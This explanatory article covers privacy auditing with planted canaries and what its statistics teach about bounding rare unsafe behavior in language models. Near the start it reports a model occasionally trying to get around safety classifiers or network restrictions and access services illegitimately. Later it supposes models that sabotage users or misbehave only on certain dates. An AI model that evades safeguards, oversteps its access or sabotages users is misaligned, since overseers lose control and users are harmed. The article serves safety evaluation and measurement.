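# What privacy auditing methods teach about statistically certifying rare unsafe model behavior

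## What do privacy audits and claims about rare unsafe behavior have in common?

Privacy auditing measures how much a trained machine-learning model reveals about individual records in its training data. An auditor adds some of a set of test records, called canaries, to the data, guesses from the trained model which ones were included, and uses the success of those guesses to estimate how much the model reveals. Research on such audits goes back to 2013, according to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025). Auditors mainly use these methods to check claims of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single person's record changes the outcome of training by much.

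AI developers face a related problem when they try to show that a model almost never does something dangerous, such as sabotaging a user's work or explaining how to build a weapon. The rate has to be very low because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If each query carries a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a model that receives a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average, and a model that receives a billion will produce a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can therefore look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it is widely used.

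Developers already publish claims of this kind. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% (one in 10,000) of the completions the company monitored. Most people would want a much lower rate for a catastrophic act.

In both fields, someone claims that a bad event is very unlikely, and someone else can run only a finite number of tests to check the claim. Privacy researchers have one large advantage because they can compare their tests against a theorem.

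### What differential privacy promises

Let D be a training dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. Let M be the training algorithm. M involves chance, so M(D) is a random outcome: train twice on the same data and two different models come out. Let S be any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that find Alice's medical note suspiciously easy to complete. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

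P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. If we ignore δ for now, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without Alice's record can have a probability of at most about 2.7 in 10,000 with her record at ε = 1, and at most about 30% at ε = 8.

ε can also be read as a limit on how well an adversary can guess whether a record was used in training. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether Alice's record is included, and an adversary guesses the result from the trained model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski) gives the best possible accuracy as e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. For an adversary who starts with any prior probability q that the record is present, *Interpreting Differential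 Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest probability the adversary can reach after seeing the model as q/(q + (1 − q)e^(−ε)). An adversary who starts at 1% can reach 2.7% for ε = 1 and 97% for ε = 8.

In theory, then, ε = 8 allows an adversary to be nearly certain about who was in the data. Yet practitioners often use values like this. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for many applications, and treats the guarantee as insufficient evidence of anonymity only above 10. These two views are compatible because the formulas give an upper bound on leakage. Kazan and colleagues assume an adversary who knows every other record in the dataset, and the algorithm may leak much less than the bound allows even to that adversary. Finding out how much less requires experiments, and this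 is a large part of the reason for auditing.

The term δ is a small allowance, typically one in 100,000 or less. Annamalai and colleagues describe it as the probability that the guarantee with ε alone fails to hold. Kazan and colleagues call that common shorthand incorrect, because an algorithm can satisfy the inequality above and still exceed the ε limit with probability greater than δ. They prove a slightly weaker result. For any δ′ larger than δ, the limit on the adversary's belief holds with probability at least 1 − δ′ if ε is made slightly larger. The increase is usually trivial. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and δ′ = 1%, the new ε is about 1.0001.

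### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The inequality has to hold for every dataset, every person and every set of outcomes. These are too many cases to test, but a proof can cover them all. The designers of a private training method know how much any one record can change the model and how much random noise the method adds to hide that change. From these they derive an upper bound on the privacy loss ε, called the proven limit.

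An attack produces the opposite kind of bound. Say an auditor finds one dataset, one record and one outcome such that the outcome turns up in 30% of training runs with the record and 5% of runs without it. Ignoring δ, the factor e^ε must be at least 6, so ε is at least 1.8. One case suffices, since the guarantee covers all of them. The resulting figure is the measured privacy loss, a lower bound. (In practice the auditor only estimates the 30% and the 5% from a limited number of runs, and has to allow for the error in both.)

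An upper bound on a harm such as privacy loss offers reassurance, while a lower bound is evidence of a problem. If a proof limits the loss to 8 and an audit measures a loss of at least 1.8, the true value lies between them, and nobody knows whether a better attack would close the gap. If the proven limit is 1 and the audit still measures 1.8, there is a mistake in the proof or the code, unless the sampling was unlucky. Steinke and colleagues say audits can be used both to check how tight the mathematical analysis is and to catch errors.

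An audit cannot establish that an algorithm satisfies its privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues write that when an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients "can be assured" that the implementation satisfies it at some level of confidence. This claim seems too strong, because the confidence level limits how often an audit wrongly rejects an implementation that satisfies the guarantee, not how often a weak attack misses a violation. Annamalai and colleagues also note that their formal definition of a correct audit would admit a procedure that passes every implementation.

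### The failure rate

For unsafe behavior, the quantity of interest is a probability. We draw a context at random from a population, meaning a distribution of prompts, conversations or tasks. The model responds, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the response counts as the unsafe behavior. The failure rate p is the probability that it does. "This model does X in fewer than one conversation in a million" means that p < 0.000001 for some population of conversations.

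Whether a failure occurs depends on two random draws, the context and the model's response to it. If q(c) is the probability of failure in context c, then p is the average of q(c) over the population of contexts. Tests that take only one response per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes lead to failures. Angell and colleagues gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response when they generated one answer to each by taking the most likely word at every step, but 74% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

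Because p is an average, it also doesn't show how failures are spread across conversations. A model that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in every conversation has the same p as a model that always fails in one conversation out of a million and never in the rest. The second model is much more dangerous if someone finds that conversation, because they can then cause the failure every time.

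Privacy loss is a worst case over all datasets and outcomes, so experiments can only raise its lower bound. A failure rate p is an average over one stated population, so random draws from that population can bound it from both sides. Failures raise the lower bound on p, and a long run of trials without failures reduces the upper bound. A safety tester can therefore get a reassuring upper bound from sampling alone, while a privacy auditor needs a proof.

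A statistical bound on a model's failure rate covers only the population sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two. The claim "there is no context in which this model fails more than one time in a million" is a worst-case claim, like differential privacy, and passing tests cannot establish it.

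### From clean trials to an upper bound

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and the model fails in x of them. If the failure rate is p, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing x failures or fewer is

P[X ≤ x] = Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. This chance shrinks as p grows. So raise p until the chance has fallen to 5%, and call that value the upper limit. Any larger failure rate would have made a result this good a less than 5% event. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning in reverse, by lowering p until the chance of x failures *or more* has fallen to 5%. The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this method in 1934, and it is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation to it. A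 tester who wants both limits to hold together at 95% confidence gives each side 2.5%, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, which applies the method to a language model's answers to one fixed prompt.

With zero failures the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, the chance that every trial comes out clean. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives

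upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation errs slightly on the cautious side. (The two-sided version replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives about 3.7/n.)

Medicine has used this formula for decades under the name "rule of three". Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. In a small trial, seeing no side effects can mean little. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of a chemotherapy drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate with the treatment is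 below 31%.

If an AI model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

Sampling can bound p from both sides, but refuting the claim takes hundreds of times fewer trials than supporting it. One failure in 10,000 trials gives a lower limit on p of about 5 in a million at 95% confidence, which is enough to reject a claimed rate of one in a million.

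### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method, not the particular result. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives statistician Jerzy Neyman's standard definition, in which a 95% confidence procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. For a test that finds no failures in 10,000 trials, this means that if the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000 or more, at most one such test in 20 would find none.

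Passing a test at 95% confidence does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose nine out of ten models that a laboratory sends for testing fail at a rate of exactly 3 in 10,000, and the tenth never fails. About 5% of the bad models will pass a 10,000-trial test by luck, along with all of the good ones, so about 31% of the models that pass are bad. Calculating the probability that a given model meets the limit requires an assumption about how common bad models were to begin with (a prior distribution), which the confidence calculation does not include. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people misread confidence in this way in every population researchers had studied, including experienced and well-educated people.

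The 5% is also unrelated to δ. The allowance δ is part of the training algorithm's privacy guarantee, whether or not anyone runs an audit. The 5% is the error rate that a tester chooses to accept, and the tester can lower it by running more trials.

The guide to misinterpretations *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. The trials must be independent, the contexts must be random draws from the population, and nobody can have selected the result for publication because it looked good. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, has a 64% chance of getting at least one test with no failures to publish.

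Privacy auditors can satisfy these assumptions more easily than safety testers can. In Steinke and colleagues' procedure, the auditor flips an independent coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, which provides the randomness that the statistics require. A safety tester can draw at random from a list of test prompts, but that doesn't ensure the list resembles what users will actually ask.

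## How does planting a record in training data reveal privacy loss?

Companies train sentence-completion software on users' emails, so one user's secret could turn up as a suggestion to another. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced canaries, records planted in training data to measure this risk. In a preliminary experiment, they added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to a collection of financial news articles and trained a small text-prediction model on the result. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the number.

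To turn this into a measurement, they drew the secret at random. They planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017", whose nine digits could have been any of a billion combinations. After training they ranked all billion versions of the sentence by the probability that the model assigned to each. The planted version came first. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. They defined the canary's exposure as

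exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A canary ranked first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked halfway down has an exposure of 1. If the canary had not been in the training data, every rank would be equally likely, because its digits are random. An exposure of 10 or more would then occur by chance about once in a thousand times, and an exposure of 30 about once in a billion.

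The team also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion feature for email, by planting canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which was too low for the team's extraction methods to recover it.

Ranking every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues also proposed comparing the canary with a random sample of alternatives. This doesn't work for the most exposed canaries, because they score better than every alternative in the sample. For these, they fitted a smooth curve to the sampled scores and calculated how much of the area under it lay beyond the canary's score. The curve matched the scores closely, but a match across most of a distribution is weak evidence about its far end, and the method can return exposures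 above the true maximum.

Exposure shows that a model has retained a secret, but it does not bound ε, which compares the probabilities of an outcome when training with and without the record. A single trained model is one sample from only one of those two cases. The direct way to estimate both probabilities is to train many models with the record and many without it.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

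Here D′ is the training dataset D with the canary added. The auditor trains many models on each dataset, with fresh randomness each time. The auditor then records each model's loss on the canary, which is low when the model predicts the canary well, and guesses "present" for every model whose loss falls below a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of guessing "present" for a model trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of that guess for a model trained without it.

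These are the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy. Take S to be the set of all models for which the auditor would guess "present". Then TPR is P[M(D′) ∈ S] and FPR is P[M(D) ∈ S], so an algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy must have

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Rearranging gives the lower bound on the privacy loss:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The guarantee also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and for the set of models where the auditor guesses "absent". That gives a mirror form, with the true negative rate TNR = 1 − FPR and the false negative rate FNR = 1 − TPR:

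ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR)

Both bounds are valid, so the auditor takes the larger. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives an example with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%. Ignoring δ, the first form gives ln 2, or 0.69, and the mirror form gives ln 3, or 1.10. The mirror form gives the larger bound whenever TPR and FPR add up to more than 1.

The auditor knows only the counts from a limited number of models, not the true rates, and putting the raw counts into the formula can give a badly wrong bound. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single true positive with no false positives would make the bound infinite, although one or two more trials could eliminate that result. Auditors therefore replace TPR with a lower confidence limit and FPR with an upper one, usually calculated by the Clopper-Pearson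 method. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Using the mirror form as well doesn't lower this confidence, because it uses the same two limits, each subtracted from 1.

### Why any canary and any attack will do

A single counterexample refutes a privacy guarantee. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit as the search for one, consisting of two datasets and a set of models. The canary doesn't have to resemble real data, and the auditor doesn't have to justify the attack, because a poor choice of either only lowers the bound on privacy loss. If the auditor ignored the model and flipped a coin, TPR and FPR would be equal, and the audit would show only that the privacy loss is at least zero, which is true of every algorithm.

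Tramèr and colleagues used this freedom to test a published training method called Backpropagation Clipping, whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. Their canary was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner, a design for which they admit they had no theoretical justification. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack answered "present" for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. At a confidence level that allows for error less than once in ten billion times, the limits were 4,491 and 274 per 100,000, and with δ = 0.00001 the bound is

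ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

This is more than ten times the claimed privacy loss. The attack missed 95% of the models that contained the canary, but it still refuted the claim because false positives were much rarer than true positives. The mirror form gives only about 0.04 here. The loss exceeded the claim because a coding error, which the developers confirmed, made the added noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size, 4,096 in this experiment. Tramèr and colleagues say 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

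If the audit had not detected the canary, it still would not have confirmed differential privacy. Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023) note in *DP-Auditorium* that confirming pure differential privacy (the version with δ = 0) from outputs alone would require an exponentially large number of samples.

### The ceiling on measured privacy loss

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and uses 97.5% confidence for each rate. The auditor guesses "present" for 400 models in the first group and none in the second. The lower limit on TPR is about 37%, and the upper limit on FPR is about 0.37%. Their ratio is about 100, so the measured privacy loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. A δ of one in 100,000 would barely change this result. A single false positive would raise the upper limit on FPR to 0.56% and reduce the measured loss to 4.2.

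Suppose the attack is perfect, with 1,000 true positives and no false positives. The limits become 99.6% and 0.37%, and the measured privacy loss is about 5.6. No attack can do better with this many models, whether the true ε is 10 or infinite. Jagielski and colleagues reached such a ceiling. With 500 models in each group and 99% confidence overall, the highest possible result is 4.54, and they obtained exactly that when they trained without noise, where there is no proven limit on ε.

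The ε an auditor can measure has a ceiling because showing that ε is large requires showing that false positives are rarer than about one in e^ε. Even if the auditor sees no false positives in n models, the upper confidence limit on their rate is still about 3.7/n, so the highest measurable ε is about ln(n/3.7). Even with a perfect attack, measuring a privacy loss of 8 takes about 11,000 models in each group, and measuring 10 takes about 81,000.

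A privacy audit thus has its own rare-event problem, with the same arithmetic as a safety test that finds no failures in n trials. With too few trials, the safety tester's upper limit on the failure rate stays high, which makes a safe model look worse than it is. The privacy auditor's lower bound on the loss stays low instead, which can make a leaky algorithm look better than it is to anyone who mistakes the bound for an estimate.

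An auditor can also calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it by counting. Pillutla and colleagues prove that the privacy inequality also holds on average over canaries and attacks drawn at random. So an auditor could plant a fresh random number as the canary in each training run, rank it against 2,999 other random numbers, and guess "present" only if it comes first. If a model were trained without the canary, all 3,000 numbers would be equally likely to rank first, so the false positive rate is exactly 1 in 3,000, and the auditor doesn't need to train any such models to measure it. If the auditor trained 100 models with canaries and detected every one, the measured privacy loss would be about 8. This method works only if the canary leaves a strong enough trace to outrank thousands of alternatives, but it reduces the number of training runs from about 22,000 to 100.

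Most audits that compare many models do count false positives, but they take a lot of computation. Pillutla and colleagues say they usually require training thousands to hundreds of thousands of models. Tramèr and colleagues could train that many because one graphics processor trained two of their digit classifiers a minute. Annamalai and colleagues note that even a few hundred training runs are infeasible for a large language model.

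### Choosing the threshold on separate data

The auditor may choose any threshold but has to choose it before counting. With 1,000 models in each group, any of the 2,000 recorded losses could serve as the threshold. An auditor who tries them all and reports the highest bound is partly selecting for luck, like a developer who tests 20 versions of a model and publishes the cleanest result. This inflates the bound, though less than picking the best of 2,000 independent tests would, because the thresholds give overlapping results.

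*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that several published audits appear to have made this mistake. In its reanalysis of earlier results, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. For an audit at 95% confidence, that would mean false alarms in up to one in five cases instead of one in 20. Valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% lower than the published ones. The error went unnoticed because most audits measure a privacy loss far below the proven limit, so even an inflated result rarely exceeds it.

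The auditor has two simple remedies. They can split the models, choosing the threshold on one part and counting on the other, or keep all the models and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the thresholds tried. Both lower the highest possible result. With 1,000 models in each group, splitting them in half reduces it from 5.6 to about 4.9, while a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 thresholds reduces it to about 4.5.

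Jagielski and colleagues trained a separate set of 1,000 models to choose their threshold. Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to choose the best of 25 candidate images and 2,000 more to choose the threshold, and used none of them in the real audit. Even careful auditors can still select among their final results. Jagielski and colleagues planted 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies of their canary and reported the best of the four results, each calculated at 99% confidence. Because they chose among four results, the confidence in the reported figure is only guaranteed to be at least 96%.

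### Designing canaries that leave a trace

The statistics ensure that a bound is valid, but the canary largely determines how high it can go. Private training limits how far any one example can move the model, so a canary has to push the model in a direction where the auditor will notice a small change. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard canary for images, a picture with a white square in one corner and a false label. On clothing images, the measured privacy loss was at most 0.11, even when they limited each example's influence but added no noise. They then built a canary that pushed the model in the direction where the ordinary training data varied least. With no noise and the same starting weights for every run, the measured loss reached the ceiling of 4.54.

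For language models, developers had mostly planted strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and concluded that their models memorized little. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that this systematically underestimates leakage, because random strings are not the text that a model memorizes most easily. Each of their canaries has a prefix followed by a secret, usually a single token, and they compared several ways of choosing the secret:

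- a random token, as in earlier work
- a "unigram" secret, one of the rarest tokens in the training data
- a "bigram" secret, chosen because it seldom follows the token before it
- a "model-based" secret, the continuation that the model itself considers least likely
- a new token, added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere except in canaries

The new token works well because a language model stores a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears only in a canary, training on that canary changes the token's numbers in a way that no other text does. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained without differential privacy, these canaries raised the true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

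Panda and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-2 with a proven limit of ε = 4. They planted about half of a set of 1,000 canaries at once, which let them measure privacy loss with only one training run. The table gives the measured privacy loss for each type of canary, averaged over four combinations of dataset and training method.

| Secret | Measured ε, 95% confidence | Measured ε, 99% confidence |
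|---|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Bigram | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Unigram | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Model-based | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An auditor who used only random tokens at 99% confidence would have measured no privacy loss. The result also depended on the prefix and on how often the model trained on each canary. In one set-up, the new-token canary gave a measured loss of 0.84 at 95% confidence with a prefix of random tokens and 0.63 with a prefix of ordinary text. It gave zero when the model trained on each canary only about once. The proven limit was 4 in every case, but at 99% confidence the audit could not have measured more than 2.99, even with 100 correct guesses out of 100.

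Better canaries don't always improve an audit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) ran one-run audits of an image classifier. Optimized canaries clearly beat random and mislabelled ones when the proven limit on privacy loss was 10, but every type gave a result close to zero when the limit was 1.

Real users don't write in tokens that don't exist, so it is unclear what an audit with such canaries measures. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested using canaries unlike the training data to approximate the worst case and canaries similar to it to approximate something closer to the average. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) tested both kinds on Private Evolution, a method for generating synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server proposes candidate texts, users' devices vote for those closest to their own records, and the system adds noise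 to the vote totals. The canary is a whole user with 64 records, and the auditor replaces about 1% of the candidates with texts designed to attract that user's votes.

They used separate groups of users to design the attack (500 users), set the threshold (500) and make the final count (1,000). For each of five canaries, they ran a million trials with the canary user eligible to take part and a million without. This many trials is practical because each one repeats only the vote and requires no model training. They also divided the permitted 5% error among the five canaries before reporting the highest result.

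Canary users with real reviews or tweets gave a measured privacy loss of between about 0.25 and 0.68, against a proven limit of 1.695. Canary users whose records were random strings gave about 1.05 to 1.11. These measurements are lower bounds, so people who write ordinary text could lose more than 0.68. When Aketi and colleagues used candidate texts that better matched what users actually write, the highest result for a real user's tweets rose to 0.93.

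## How much can a single training run reveal?

Audits that compare many models are practical only when training takes little computing time. If training a model takes a month, training it 1,000 times on the same computers takes 83 years. A developer could instead audit a smaller model trained with the same code. This might expose a coding error that affects both models, but a lower bound on the smaller model's privacy loss does not apply to the larger one.

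Steinke and colleagues instead plant many canaries in one training run and make a separate guess about each. Other researchers had already tried this, but they assumed without justification that the guesses were independent. The guesses all come from the same model, so they can easily depend on one another. Steinke and colleagues proved that an auditor can count the guesses even when they do.

### The procedure

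1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. Heads means that the canary joins the ordinary records in the training data, and tails means that it stays out.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, which should be high if the model trained on it. An auditor who sees only the finished model can use the model's loss on the canary, with the sign reversed. An auditor who can watch the training can add up how far each update moved the model in the direction that the canary would have pushed it.
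4. The auditor guesses "included" for the canaries with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor checks the guesses against the coin flips and counts the correct ones.

The canaries that stayed out replace the hundreds of models that an ordinary audit trains without the canary.

### From correct guesses to a bound

Take the case δ = 0, and suppose the auditor makes r guesses. If the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with privacy loss ε, then for every number v

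P[at least v correct guesses] ≤ P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v]

In other words, the auditor can do no better than someone whose guesses are each correct independently with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

The proof by Steinke and colleagues establishes the binomial limit by considering the coins one at a time. Treating all the canaries as one large change to the dataset would give a very weak guarantee, because differential privacy allows a loss of up to mε when m records change together. For example, suppose the auditor sees the trained model and knows how the first nine coins landed. Before training, the tenth coin was equally likely to be heads or tails. Training with the tenth canary and training without it are the two cases that differential privacy compares, so this model is at most e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of either result for the tenth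 coin are at most e^ε to 1, or a probability of e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This ceiling holds however the first nine coins landed, so we can add up the guesses one by one, and the total number correct stays within the binomial limit even if the guesses depend heavily on one another.

Nobody can tighten this limit in general, because a simple algorithm called randomized response reaches it. The algorithm reports each coin flip separately, and each report is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

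Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 700 right. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a privacy loss of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Some of the correct guesses may be luck, so the auditor uses the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the accuracy, which is about 67.5% at 95% confidence. The measured privacy loss is then ln(0.675/0.325), or about 0.73.

More guesses reduce this correction. At ε = 4 the highest expected accuracy is 98.2%, and Steinke and colleagues calculate that an auditor who achieves it over 10,000 guesses measures a loss of 3.87. As in a many-model audit, the number of trials limits the loss that can be measured. Even if all r guesses are correct, the measured loss is at most about ln(r/3) at 95% confidence, so measuring a loss of 8 takes about 9,000 correct guesses. Those guesses can all be about canaries in one model, so the auditor doesn't have to train 9,000 models.

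### Why auditors abstain

Steinke and colleagues illustrate the value of abstaining with an idealized algorithm. For each of 100,000 canaries, it starts with +1 if the canary was included and −1 if it was not, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, and publishes the result. The true ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor who guesses about every canary is right 69% of the time, which gives a measured loss of about 0.8. If the auditor guesses about only the 1,510 most extreme scores, 1,439 guesses (95%) are correct, and the measured loss rises to 2.675. With even fewer guesses, accuracy keeps rising, but the allowance for luck grows faster, so the measured loss falls.

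This was the best result the method could give, and it is still well below 4.38. It falls short because a score is strong enough evidence for ε = 4.38 only if it lies beyond about 8.8 in either direction. Only about five of the 100,000 canaries will have such a score, and five correct guesses prove very little.

The allowance δ lowers the result a little further. Across 100,000 canaries, the theorem must allow up to two extra correct guesses on average. That is only two in 1,510, but an algorithm could reveal 40 canaries in one run out of 20 and none in the others. An auditor with one run cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that it was the run that revealed 40. Without the δ term, the same guesses would give a result of about 2.8.

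The auditor also has to decide how many guesses to make, which can bring back the selection problem that inflated results in many-model audits. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this should lower the stated confidence but call it a minor issue that most auditors ignore. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) likewise searches every combination and reports the maximum. Auditors have little reason to take this shortcut, because a variant of the theorem lets them choose the number of guesses after seeing the scores.

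### Results on real training

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. At each step, DP-SGD computes every example's gradient (how that example would change the model), shortens any gradient above a maximum length, sums the gradients and adds random noise. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 5,000 canaries and a training set of 50,000. When the proven limits on privacy loss were 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured losses of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. At the limit of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

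To get these results, the auditor watched every training step and inserted artificial gradients directly. An auditor who could only add images and examine the finished model measured less privacy leakage. Giving that auditor more canaries did not always help, and Steinke and colleagues suggest that the model may not have had the capacity to memorize them all.

Image canaries can also fail because the training process removes them. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* used 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries in a one-run audit of a defence that filtered out about 75% of them, and the measured loss fell substantially. This is weak evidence that the defence protects people, because an ordinary photograph with the right label might pass the filter and leave as much trace as it would without the defence.

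### Three violations that one run can miss

A one-run audit can miss a total failure of privacy, even with ideal canaries and ideal guesses. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) proves this with three toy algorithms. None of them satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε, yet the auditor's accuracy can stay close to chance for each one.

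Name and Shame picks one record at random and publishes it. If the auditor plants 1,000 canaries and the algorithm publishes one of them, the auditor knows the result of one coin flip for certain and nothing about the other 999. Guessing on all of them gives 500.5 correct answers on average, compared with 500 by chance. Abstaining on the other 999 leaves one correct guess, which is weak evidence because a random guess has a 50% chance of being right. Abstention helps only when the algorithm exposes enough records that the correct guesses are unlikely to be luck.

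All or Nothing publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor gets every guess right in the disastrous case and half of them right in the other, so the expected accuracy is at most

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/2 = 1/2 + p/2

If p is one in 1,000, this is 50.05%. Planting more canaries doesn't help, since the auditor sees either all of them or none. In 999 audits out of 1,000, the auditor will find nothing wrong.

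Keinan and colleagues note that this problem affects any audit that runs the algorithm only a few times. An auditor who ran it 100 times would still have a 90% chance of missing the disaster, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of catching a rare event depends on the number of independent draws of whatever the event depends on, and thousands of canaries in one model share a single draw of the training randomness.

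The same applies to tests of unsafe behavior. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a model that sabotages its users. A developer could hold ten million conversations with one trained model and learn almost nothing about that rate. This is a serious problem if the developer retrains the model and relies on the old results, but not if the claim is only about the tested model, since each conversation is a new sample of its behavior. Conversations with one model can also share a condition that affects how it behaves. If a model misbehaves only on certain dates, a million conversations held on one afternoon test only one date.

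The third algorithm, XOR, takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry, and differential privacy is meant to protect against an adversary with that much knowledge. The one-run auditor doesn't know any of the coin flips. Whatever one canary's entry is, the others are equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the published answer doesn't help the auditor guess it.

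Keinan and colleagues also prove when a one-run audit works. As the auditor adds canaries, the measured loss approaches the true ε if and only if the number of canaries whose privacy loss is close to the maximum grows without limit. Randomized response meets this condition because it treats each record separately.

### Canaries that interfere less

DP-SGD mixes records more mildly than XOR does. It adds up the gradients of many examples at each step, so one canary can hide or imitate another's trace. Auditors who can insert gradients directly usually avoid this interference by having each canary change a different model parameter, which limits the number of canaries to the number of parameters.

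This limit may be too conservative. In simulations of DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters and ε = 2, Keinan and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. Past a certain point, the interference outweighed the benefit of adding canaries. They also suggest revealing the true coin flip to the auditor after each guess, so that the auditor can subtract the effect of canaries whose flips are already known. The bound is still valid because the ceiling on each guess holds even when the auditor knows the earlier flips. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive audit kept improving.

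An auditor who can add only images has less control. *Detectability without Interference* starts with training images that strongly affect the model's loss on themselves but only weakly affect its loss on each other. It then adjusts the images so that the model's internal representations of them point in unrelated directions. On CIFAR-10, this reduced interference between the images about tenfold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack detected 31% of the included canaries, up from 11%. It detected 22% of mislabelled images and only 5% of ordinary images, the rate expected from chance.

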